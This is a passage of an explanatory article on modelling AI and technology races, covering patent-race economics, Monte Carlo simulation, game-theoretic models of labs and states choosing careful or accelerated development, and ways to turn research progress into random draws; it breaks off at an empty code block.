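# Simulating AI and technology races with random research progress and Monte Carlo estimates

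## What a simulated technology race is

A simulated technology race is a computer model of a contest in which two or more players, usually companies or states, try to reach a decisive technology first, and chance partly determines when their research succeeds. The modeller sets the rules, runs the whole contest many times with new random draws, and averages the outcomes. The average estimates how well a strategy or policy performs under those rules.

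Such simulations are one kind of race model. A race model is any model, simulated or not, in which players compete to reach a technology first and their choices affect speed, risk or both. Economists built early race models to study patents. AI policy researchers now use them to study questions such as how much faster competing laboratories develop AI than they would under a common rule, or whether a leading state could persuade a rival to stand down.

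### One run from start to finish

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, model two states that compete for transformative AI, by which they mean a breakthrough large enough to change the strategic situation. Each state holds a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, and one of them starts ahead. Time passes in periods, and each period runs in the same order:

1. Each state chooses whether to invest in research, which costs it 1.
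2. Chance decides what the research yields. A state that invests makes a discovery with a fixed probability. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both states.
3. The states learn whether a discovery has carried either of them over the threshold for transformative AI. Neither knows beforehand where the threshold lies.
4. The state in the lead may share some of its knowledge with the other. If nobody has crossed the threshold, a new period begins.

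Once a state crosses the threshold, the moves stop. In every later period, the winner receives a benefit and the loser takes a loss, on top of what both earn from ordinary AI. A state's payoff is the sum of these amounts, with later periods counting for less, and it measures how good the outcome is for that state.

In one of the paper's worked cases, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, and each discovery that extends the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one. If only the leader does research, the race ends in any given period with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and lasts 25 periods on average. The length varies widely, with about 18 percent of such races ending within five periods and about 4 percent still going after eighty.

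A simulated race can have a random outcome even if research progress is predictable. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game between companies in which a safe move always advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The length of the race is random, because from the fifth round on it stops after each round with probability 0.2. It lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end takes a prize of 100. A final random draw can then wipe out everything a company has earned, which is more likely the more unsafe moves it made.

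### Why the modeller repeats the run

In a simple race, two laboratories, A and B, compete to make a breakthrough first, and the winner gets a prize of 100. The arrival rate is the chance per unit of time that a laboratory makes its breakthrough, given that it has not yet done so. It is 0.2 per year for A and 0.1 for B. A gets either 100 or nothing in a single run, so the value of its position has to be estimated by averaging over many runs. If A wins 655 of 1,000 simulated runs, its average is 65.5. The exact value is 66.7, and the difference is sampling error, which tends to shrink as the number of runs grows.

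The same two laboratories can illustrate the basic vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One simulated race from start to finish, with one set of random draws | B gets lucky in the second year and wins |
| Scenario | A fixed set of assumptions (players, rules, inputs) under which the modeller makes many runs | Two laboratories, arrival rates of 0.2 and 0.1, a prize of 100 |
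| Strategy | A player's rule for choosing a move from what it knows at the time | "Keep researching until year ten, then give up if nobody has won" |
| Expected payoff | The average payoff over all possible runs, weighted by probability | Two chances in three of winning 100, so 66.7 for A |
| Monte Carlo estimate | The average over a finite number of random runs, which stands in for the exact expected value | 65.5 for A after 1,000 runs |
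| Equilibrium | A set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone | Both race at full speed, and either would expect less if it alone slowed down |

To estimate a policy's effect, the modeller changes the relevant rule, runs the new scenario as many times as the old one, and compares the two averages.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of a research race with random timing comes from the economics of patents. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms each spend a sum once, at the outset, and the money buys a random completion date. The earliest date wins the prize. Loury gave the waiting times an exponential distribution, which means that a firm's arrival rate stays constant for as long as it waits. If firm *i*'s spending gives it the arrival rate *h*ᵢ, then

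P(firm *i* finishes first) = *h*ᵢ / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ),

and the expected wait until somebody finishes is 1 / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ). For laboratories A and B this gives A a chance of 0.2/0.3, or two in three, and an expected wait of three years and four months. Loury's firms each spend less as rivals multiply, yet the innovation arrives sooner, and each firm spends more than would be best for all of them together. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially optimal level.

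In these early models, no firm could ever pull ahead because past research had no effect on a firm's current chances, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In models without chance, the smallest head start was enough to make the rival quit. Fudenberg and colleagues split research into two stages, so that a firm that had fallen behind could still take the lead by finishing the first stage before its rival. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, then combined random progress with players who react to each other during the race. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reported much the same from a two-stage race between two firms.

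The practice of running a simulation many times with random numbers came from physics. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann worked out the Monte Carlo method at Los Alamos in the late 1940s to follow neutrons through fissile material. The equations could not be solved exactly, so a computer used random numbers to trace many individual neutrons and tallied what happened to them. Playing out a conflict move by move is an older practice that came from the military. From the 1820s the Prussian army trained officers with *Kriegsspiel*, a map game in which an umpire rolled dice to settle combat. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, had officials and scholars act out political crises.

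### Algebra, sampled runs and role-play

Because of these mixed origins, people use the word "simulation" for different activities. It can mean a game that the modeller solves by algebra, or an exercise in which people play the competitors, as in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on sessions of a role-play called Intelligence Rising. In this report, it means a computer model with random draws.

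Many well-known results about AI races come from algebra rather than sampled runs. Chance enters these models as a probability in a formula. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, teams choose each round between safe and unsafe development and share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. With some probability, an unsafe team gets caught and earns nothing that round. If an unsafe team works twice as fast as its one safe rival and has an even chance of getting caught, it expects ½ × ⅔ of the market, or *b*/3. The safe team expects ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 of the market, or 2*b*/3, minus the cost of safety. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also obtain their payoffs in closed form, even when the technology can arrive at random in any round.

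Algebra is enough when the state of a race at any moment has a short description. Two models in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis (Vickers, 1985), show roughly where it stops being enough. The first is a tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead. Only the gap between the players matters, and the whole model can be solved with algebra. A player who is *n* stages ahead completes the next stage first with probability 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is two in three for a lead of one stage, four in five for two, and eight in nine for three. The second model is closer to a real race, because the prize goes to the first player to complete a given number of stages. Both players' positions matter in this model, and Vickers proved some results about it and used a numerical computation to illustrate the rest.

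A race model can be solved numerically without sampling. With two players and ten stages, there are only 100 combinations of positions before somebody wins, and a computer can work backwards from the finish through all of them without random draws. Stafford and Trager describe their approach as partly analytical and partly computational. They prove that if ordinary AI advances bring small enough benefits, a laggard that starts far enough behind never does research. Their more surprising finding, that in some cases a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, rests partly on numerical work. In the worked case above, with high stakes for winning and losing, a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard stands down holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard would rather race if the gap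 is one discovery, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself if the gap is three.

Sampling is useful when there are too many combinations to list. Five players with ten stages each make 100,000 combinations, and adding ten possible budgets and ten possible safety records for each player raises the count to a million billion. A sampled run passes only through the combinations that occur in it, so the modeller can include several players, many stages, and strategies that respond to a rival's breakthrough or an accident. The method estimates how well the modeller's chosen strategies perform, but finding good strategies is a separate and harder problem.

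When better AI systems speed up research on their successors, this feedback is often a reason to sample, but it does not by itself make sampling necessary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on the patent-race literature and makes research ten times as productive at the end of the period studied as at the start, for the same computing power. The model still gives a formula for the arrival date, because a laboratory's progress follows a smooth path once the laboratory has fixed the share of its computing power that goes to research. Such a formula would be much harder to find if breakthroughs came at random and each one changed both the odds of the next and the rivals' behaviour.

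A simulation can include more detail than a proof, but each batch of runs covers only one scenario and carries sampling error, whereas a proof covers every value of the inputs that satisfies its conditions. It therefore makes sense to test the program first on a case with a known answer, such as laboratories A and B, and to move on to harder cases only when the averages settle near 66.7.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

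The random draws represent chance within the race: even someone who knew the odds perfectly could not know in which year the breakthrough would come. Vickers calls this technological uncertainty and distinguishes it from a player's ignorance of what its rivals will do, since technological uncertainty would exist even with only one firm in the field. Averaging over many runs deals well with technological uncertainty.

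Input uncertainty comes from not knowing the true values of a model's inputs, and more runs do not reduce it. Gan takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. In his model, laboratories run more risk than they would under a common rule, partly because they compete for commercial leadership and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates. The competition explains 65 percent of the extra risk if the starting probability is 75 percent, and 44 percent if it is 25 percent (both figures average over the order in which he removes the two causes). Whether competition accounts for most of the extra risk therefore depends on an input that nobody has measured.

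Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right players, moves and causal links. It arose early in the patent literature. In Loury's model, where firms pay for all their research at the start, each firm does less research when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde changed one assumption in 1980, letting firms pay as they go until one succeeds, and found that more rivals make each firm work faster. Vickers warned that the comparison is not quite like with like, because research effort is a lump sum in one model and a rate of spending in the other. He still found it "rather unsatisfactory" to have two models with dissimilar results and little ground for choosing between them.

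## Defining the players, their choices and their payoffs

Before drawing any random numbers, a modeller must decide who is racing, what they can do, and what each outcome is worth to them. These decisions often determine whether a model favours racing or restraint.

### Players and moves

Most models of the AI race have two players. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states competing for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. They justify using two players on the grounds that few places have the computing infrastructure and the talent. Abraham and colleagues also use two countries, and assume that governments guide what their companies do. The players are companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and in Gan's model.

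In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and costs the firms nothing else. The firms ignore harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took it into account. A modeller who replaces the firms with states should therefore also change the payoffs, since a government would presumably count at least the harm to its own citizens.

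The simplest approach is to give each player a single choice between two speeds. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses for maximum safety. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm pick any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. The leader can then do something that a single choice rules out: race some distance past the level that safety research can handle, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up.

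Players may also choose what to deploy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) lets a state wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. In one numerical example, both states always use the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, a state that has fallen behind may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may too. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make the race more dangerous, because both states then use a version they would otherwise have avoided.

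Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. In the one-shot version, both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Preemptive strikes make the situation even less stable, but shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

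### What winning, losing and catastrophe are worth

The units of a payoff are arbitrary, but the relative spacing between outcomes matters. Stafford and colleagues give the winner 0, the loser −*e*, and both players −1 if there is a disaster. They call *e* the enmity between the players and keep it between 0 and 1, so that losing is always better than disaster. With *e* at 0.3, the drop from losing to disaster is more than twice the drop from winning to losing. With *e* at 0.6, it is only two-thirds as large, so a player that is behind has more reason to cut corners. Roussel and colleagues set a safe win at 1 and let the loss from a catastrophe exceed 1, so that the fear of disaster can outweigh the value of winning.

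A modeller also has to decide whom a catastrophe harms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a setback can happen only to a player who wins or ties for first place, and that player then loses everything it earned from the task. This assumption would suit a company that goes bankrupt over its own faulty product, but not a loss of control over AI that harms the loser too. If a catastrophe harms everyone, a player who holds back is still exposed to the risks its rival takes, so it has less reason to hold back.

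### RAND's race between two countries

Abraham and colleagues' game for RAND is small enough to work through in full. Two countries compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND defines as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country then gets AGI first. The game has four inputs:

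- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerated.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country finishes first against an accelerating one. It is below one half.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. Two careful countries therefore expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* each. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the gain from accelerating against a careful rival:

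(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

If the rival is already accelerating, a country that joins in expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, and one that stays careful expects *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*. Both amounts include *c*, so it drops out, and the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This is positive whenever coming first is worth more than coming second. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, and it is the best choice whatever the rival does if

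(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table gives one country's expected payoff for one shared cost below 1.6 and one above it.

| Shared cost | The country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | Careful | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| *c* = 1 | Accelerate | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| *c* = 3 | Careful | 6.0 | 1.4 |
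| *c* = 3 | Accelerate | 4.6 | 3.0 |

When *c* is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When *c* is 3, the race is a coordination game. Each country does best by copying its rival, so there are two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both accelerating. Neither country gains by accelerating if the other is careful, but each still needs to be confident that the other will be careful.

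The result depends on the rule that both countries lose *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first. If they instead lost *c* only when the winner had accelerated, then with the same numbers, accelerating would be the better choice against a careful rival only if *c* were below about 2.3, and against an accelerating rival only if *c* were below about 5.3. Above 5.3, a country should be careful whatever its rival does, because finishing first carefully would prevent the harm. This cannot happen in RAND's game as long as *x* is below one half and *A* exceeds *B*.

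### When AGI may take many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the race continue over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect a return on ordinary AI progress before they play again. If both stick to their first choice, a country's expected payoff is

its payoff when AGI arrives + *p*/(1 − *p*) × its return per round,

where *p*/(1 − *p*) is the average number of rounds that pass without AGI.

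If *p* is 0.9, there are nine such rounds on average, and these returns can outweigh the prize. In the case above with *c* = 1, suppose two careful countries earn 1 each per round, two accelerating countries earn 0.8 each, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. Against a careful rival, a careful country expects 6 + 9 × 1 = 15 and an accelerating country expects 6.6 + 9 × 1.5 = 20.1, so accelerating is still the better choice. Being careful would be better if the careful country's return per round were just 0.07 higher than the accelerating country's.

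The countries can also react to each other. Suppose that both begin carefully, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. The country that accelerates first now earns the 1.5 for at most one round, and its expected payoff falls from 20.1 to about 13. Staying careful is worth 15, so both countries stay careful. This works only if each country can detect what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

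In this game, acceleration affects which country gets AGI first, but not the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Two accelerating countries get AGI no sooner than two careful ones, so a modeller cannot use the game to value the extra time that a slower race would give to safety research. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed probability among their model's limitations, mainly because the chance of AGI may rise as knowledge accumulates. In a model with arrival rates, speed also affects timing. If laboratories A and B from the earlier example both work 50% faster, their odds of winning stay at two to one, but the expected wait falls from three years four months to about two years three months.

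### A race that the size of the catastrophe does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion than RAND's, namely that a shared catastrophe does not deter players from racing, however bad it is. Two players are close to having AGI, and each decides whether to deploy before the other does. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

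leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If the follower's share *S* is below one half, leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), a threshold that does not contain *D*.

Suppose that the follower gets nothing, AGI is safe with probability 0.5, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. A player then prefers leading to following when *V* exceeds 20, but leading has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds 120. If *V* is 60, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50, so both rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 20 and raises the upper one to 1,020.

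Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have an even stronger motive to rush. If a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, and *D* is 100, it sees an extra benefit of 10 in going first. That cancels the whole cost of deployment and lowers the threshold from 20 to 0. The benefit grows with *D*, so such a player has more reason to hurry when the catastrophe would be worse.

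Tan's remedies make the two payoffs differ in other ways. In the example with *D* at 100, a penalty of 200 that falls only on a leader whose AGI proves unsafe would raise the threshold from 20 to 220, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. Guaranteeing the follower about 45 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that no player could post that much collateral against global ruin, and treats the penalty as a guide to the direction of policy.

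The value of AGI in this model follows the kind of random path that financial economists use for asset prices. As Tan points out, neither threshold depends on how fast the value grows or how much it fluctuates. Simulating thousands of paths could show how soon the value passes the threshold of 20, but would not change that threshold.

RAND's game and Tan's model are more alike than their conclusions suggest, because the shared cost also drops out of RAND's game once the rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues study a choice made before the race begins, when the rival may still hold back. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will continue regardless, so a player gains no safety by waiting. Tan's conclusion depends on that assumption. When Tan applies the same algebra to a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back keeps the peace, the threshold for striking first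 rises with the cost of war. With the numbers above, it would be 120 instead of 20. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster also hits both firms, but a high enough risk rules out permanent racing because a leader that pauses keeps earning while safety research catches up.

### When the payoffs settle the answer

A player's beliefs about what will happen if it holds back can matter more than any other input. A simple example shows this without a simulation. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing 0 and a catastrophe −90 to both players, and that whoever builds the technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Going first is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. If nobody will build the technology when the player holds back, and that outcome is worth 0, the player should hold back. If its rival will build the technology anyway, holding back is worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 90 = −18 under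 the same payoffs and risk, so the player should go first.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds. An agreement to hold back is then stable if the chance of catastrophe exceeds

gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The formula omits the payoff from losing, although fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. RAND's threshold includes that payoff, as *B*, because somebody always builds AGI in RAND's game.

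Roussel and colleagues show that whether two states race or pause depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do. If the harm is low, both race, and if it is very high, both pause. In between, they can face a coordination game like RAND's, or the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage lowers the level of harm at which pausing becomes rational. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also lowers it, since neither side can then be sure that a sprint would succeed.

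A payoff can also give players no reason for restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This payoff excludes catastrophe, and safety work slows capability growth, so both countries cut safety to the lowest workable level. The model illustrates what happens if governments care only about relative power, but it is not evidence that they do.

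### A worked example

A small race with invented numbers can be carried through every later step of building a model. Its rules are as follows:

- The leader has 2 stages left and the follower has 3. Each stage takes one breakthrough.
- At the start, each player commits to Careful or Fast for the whole race, without knowing the other's choice.
- Both players have the same arrival rate if they are Careful. Fast multiplies a player's arrival rate by 1.5.
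- The first player to complete its stages wins. The winner's technology causes a catastrophe with probability 5 percent if the winner was Careful and 20 percent if it was Fast.
- A safe win is worth 100, losing to a safe winner is worth 50, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both players.

In this game, unlike RAND's, a player's speed affects both who wins and when, and the danger depends only on the winner's choice. The expected payoffs at the finish follow from the rules.

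| Winner's choice | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |
| Fast | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.80 × 50 = 40 |

Going Fast makes a win more likely but less valuable. Against a Careful rival, winning instead of losing raises a Careful player's payoff by 95 − 47.5 = 47.5, but a Fast player's by only 80 − 47.5 = 32.5. Fast is therefore the better choice only if it multiplies the player's chance of winning by more than 47.5/32.5, or about 1.46. Against a Fast rival, the threshold is 55/40, or about 1.38.

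These break-even figures are sensitive to the value of losing, as the next table shows.

| Value of losing to a safe winner | Break-even multiple against a Careful rival | Break-even multiple against a Fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| 80 | 4.75 | 1.94 |
| 90 | Fast never pays | 2.88 |

If losing to a safe winner is worth 90, losing to a Careful rival has an expected payoff of 85.5, which is more than the 80 from winning Fast. Playing Fast against a Careful rival is then never worthwhile, however much it raises the chance of winning. The same is true if losing to a safe winner stays at 50 but a catastrophe is worth −300, because winning Fast then has an expected payoff of 20 and losing to a Careful rival 32.5. Against a Fast rival, changing the catastrophe payoff to −300 raises the break-even multiple from 1.38 to 2.5. Unlike in Tan's model, the size of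 the catastrophe does not cancel out here, because a Careful winner makes the outcome safer for both players.

With the original payoffs of 100, 50 and 0, each player's choice depends on how much going Fast raises their chance of winning.

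## Turning research progress into random draws

Whether going Fast is worthwhile depends on how the model turns research effort into breakthroughs. Two processes with the same average speed can give the leader very different chances of winning, so a modeller has to choose between them deliberately.

### A constant arrival rate

The simplest process gives each player a fixed arrival rate. As *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) sets out for patent races, a player with arrival rate *a* succeeds by time *t* with probability

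1 − e^(−*at*).

Laboratory A, with a rate of 0.2 per year, has an 18 percent chance of success in the first year and a 63 percent chance within five years. Its average wait is 1/*a*, or five years, but half of all waits are shorter than three and a half years, and one in twenty is longer than fifteen.

As in Loury's patent race, player 1, with rate *a*, beats player 2, with rate *b*, with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A program needs one random number between 0 and 1 for each player:

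```
time_1 = -ln(random()) / a
time_2 = -ln(random()) / b
the player with the smaller time wins
```

A deadline is easy to add. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) considers patent races in which an innovation that arrives too late earns nothing. If laboratories A and B have five years, A wins 52 percent of races, B wins 26 percent, and neither finishes in time in the remaining 22 percent.

With a constant arrival rate, A's chance of success in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has already worked. If A has worked for ten years without success, that chance is still 18 percent, the same as when it started.

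A one-stage race with constant rates therefore cannot represent a lead. Suppose A starts three years before B and has not succeeded by the time B joins. A's chance of winning from that moment is two in three, the same as if they had started together. Giving A a higher arrival rate would not represent the lead either, because it would make A faster for the rest of the race.

The process also guarantees that somebody succeeds eventually. That was a reasonable assumption for the developers of synthetic human insulin in the 1970s, but not for the researchers who pursued cold fusion after 1989. *Distributional Competition* (2026) allows for failure by letting a firm's breakthrough time be infinite with some probability. In a program, this takes one extra draw at the start of each run to decide whether the player's approach can work. Each year without success then makes it less likely that the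 approach is workable. If A's approach starts with a 50 percent chance of being workable, ten years without success cut that chance to 12 percent, and A's chance of a breakthrough in the following year falls from 9 percent to 2 percent.

### Several stages

Splitting the research into stages is the easiest way to represent a lead. In the worked example, the leader has 2 stages left and the follower has 3, and each stage has its own exponential waiting time. The program draws one breakthrough after another:

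```
while leader_left > 0 and follower_left > 0:
    time = time - ln(random()) / (a + b)
    if random() < a / (a + b):
        leader_left = leader_left - 1
    else:
        follower_left = follower_left - 1
```

If neither player changes speed during the race, the leader's chance of winning has an exact formula. Suppose that the leader needs *m* more breakthroughs and the follower *n*, and that each new breakthrough is the leader's with probability *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *m* + *n* − 1 breakthroughs, exactly one of them must have finished. It does no harm to imagine that they carry on to that point even if the race has already ended, so the leader wins if at least *m* of these breakthroughs are its own:

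P(leader wins) = sum over *k* from *m* to *m* + *n* − 1 of C(*m* + *n* − 1, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*m* + *n* − 1 − *k*).

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *N*. Pascal and Fermat solved the same problem in 1654 when they worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game.

With 2 and 3 stages left, four breakthroughs are enough to settle the race. At equal speeds, there are 16 equally likely orders in which they can fall. The leader loses only if it makes none of the four (one order) or just one (four orders), so it wins in 11 of the 16, or 68.75 percent. If only the follower goes Fast, *p* falls to 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the leader wins with probability

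1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.525.

The table applies the formula to two other races as well.

| Stages left (leader, follower) | Equal speeds | Only the follower goes Fast | Only the leader goes Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 and 3 | 68.75% | 52.5% | 82.1% |
| 20 and 30 | about 92% | about 51% | over 99% |

In the second and third rows, the leader has two-thirds as much work left as the follower. If each stage in the longer race takes a tenth as long on average, the two races also have the same average finishing times and differ only in the spread around them. For a player with *k* stages left, the standard deviation of the finishing time is 1/√*k* of the average. This is 71 percent for two stages but only 22 percent for twenty, because lucky and unlucky stages tend to offset each other. The same proportional lead is therefore much safer in the longer race.

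A Fast follower works 1.5 times as quickly as a Careful leader but has 1.5 times as many stages to complete, so on average they finish at the same time. The leader still wins slightly more than half of these races. Because the leader has fewer stages, its finishing time has a longer tail, and a few very slow runs pull up its average.

The number of stages can also change the players' choices. By the break-even figure from the previous section, going Fast is worthwhile for the follower only if it multiplies their chance of winning by more than 1.46. Against a Careful leader, it multiplies that chance by 1.2 in the one-stage race, by 1.52 when the leader has 2 stages left and the follower has 3, and by more than 6 when they have 20 and 30 left.

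*Chasing Contests* (2024) models the smallest such race, with two breakthroughs, one of which the leader has already made. If both players kept working at the same rate with no deadline, the leader would win three times in four. The paper gives both breakthroughs the same arrival rate, so knowledge gained from the first does not speed up the second. The search for each breakthrough is also memoryless, meaning that a player that has spent five years on it is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun.

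### Knowledge that builds up

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, removes this last restriction by letting the arrival rate depend on past work. A firm with current research effort *u* and a stock of knowledge *z* has the arrival rate

*h* = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*,

where *λ* is the effect of current effort, *γ* the effect of past effort, and *ψ* determines whether extra knowledge adds more and more to the rate or less and less. The stock grows by *u* and loses a fraction *δ* per unit of time, for example because experienced staff leave. Setting *γ* to zero brings back the race without memory.

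```
for each short time step dt:
    rate = lambda * effort + gamma * knowledge^psi
    if random() < 1 - exp(-rate * dt): the player succeeds
    knowledge = knowledge + (effort - delta * knowledge) * dt
```

Suppose that each year of past work adds 0.04 to a player's arrival rate, current effort has no immediate effect, and players don't forget. A player that starts from nothing takes a little over six years on average to succeed. If one of two equal players has a two-year head start, it wins 64 percent of the races that are still undecided when the other begins. Forgetting makes the head start fade. With *δ* at 0.2 per year, the knowledge gap halves in three and a half years.

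In most models with random stages, the follower does less research than the leader and tends to fall further behind. Doraszelski finds that when knowledge accumulates, the follower eventually works harder than the leader, because a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off. He argues that this fits some real cases better. When the chip designer Transmeta unveiled a power-saving processor in 2000, Intel promised to match its power consumption the following year.

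### Steady growth with noise

Progress can also be a continuous quantity that grows at a steady rate, with random fluctuations, until it crosses a threshold. For growth *g* and noise *v*, each time step adds

*g* × d*t* + *v* × √d*t* × *Z*,

where *Z* is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

```
while progress < threshold:
    progress = progress + g * dt + v * sqrt(dt) * normal()
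    time = time + dt
```

A player at distance *d* from the threshold takes *d*/*g* on average to reach it, with a standard deviation of *v*√*d*/*g*^1.5. If *g* and *v* are both 1 and the player has two units to go, the average is 2 years and the standard deviation is 1.4 years. A player with two stages left and an arrival rate of 1 per year has the same average and standard deviation.

This process suits research that advances through many small improvements. It assumes that good and bad luck are equally likely and that very large surprises are extremely rare. *Dynamic Bertrand Oligopoly* (2010) simulates such paths for two firms' remaining capacity, which shrinks over time. It finds that even when both firms start with the same capacity, which one will have more at a given moment is uncertain.

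A modeller can apply the noise to the gap between two players without tracking their separate positions. *A Linear Quadratic Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Game with Time Delay* (2020) does this for two firms competing for a market, where the firm with the weaker technology temporarily loses customers to its rival. The gap is enough if profits depend only on who is ahead, but a race to a threshold also requires the players' positions, because a one-unit gap can occur near the start or just before the finish.

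### Rare large jumps

Some research advances through occasional discoveries that are worth years of ordinary work. A jump process adds them to steady growth. Jumps arrive at a constant rate *j*, and each has a random size:

progress at time *t* = *gt* + the sum of all jumps up to *t*.

```
for each short time step dt:
    progress = progress + g * dt
    if random() < 1 - exp(-j * dt):
        progress = progress + jump_size()
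```

Take a leader that is 20 years of steady work from the finish and a follower that is 30 years away. Without noise, the leader always wins. Now suppose that each player also has a 1 percent chance per year of a discovery large enough to finish the race at once. The follower wins if it makes such a discovery before the leader either makes one or finishes by steady work, which happens with probability

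½ × (1 − e^(−2 × 0.01 × 20)) = 0.16.

If the annual chance of a jump is 5 percent, the follower wins 43 percent of the time. Most races then end with a jump, and a player's position matters little, as in a one-stage race.

Players may be able to choose how often their progress jumps. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that a follower is more likely than a leader to choose a riskier research path that takes the same effort on average. A player that is behind gains little from finishing on schedule, since the leader will probably have won by then. A model that gives every player the same fixed noise leaves out this choice.

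### From a lead straight to a win probability

The last approach does not simulate research at all. It converts the leader's advantage into a probability of winning with a single formula, which economists call a contest function. Roussel and colleagues use a logistic one. If the frontrunner's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ and both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

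*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)).

The parameter *σ* controls the noise. When it is close to zero, the smallest lead decides the race, and when it is very large, the race is a coin toss. The program needs one line:

```
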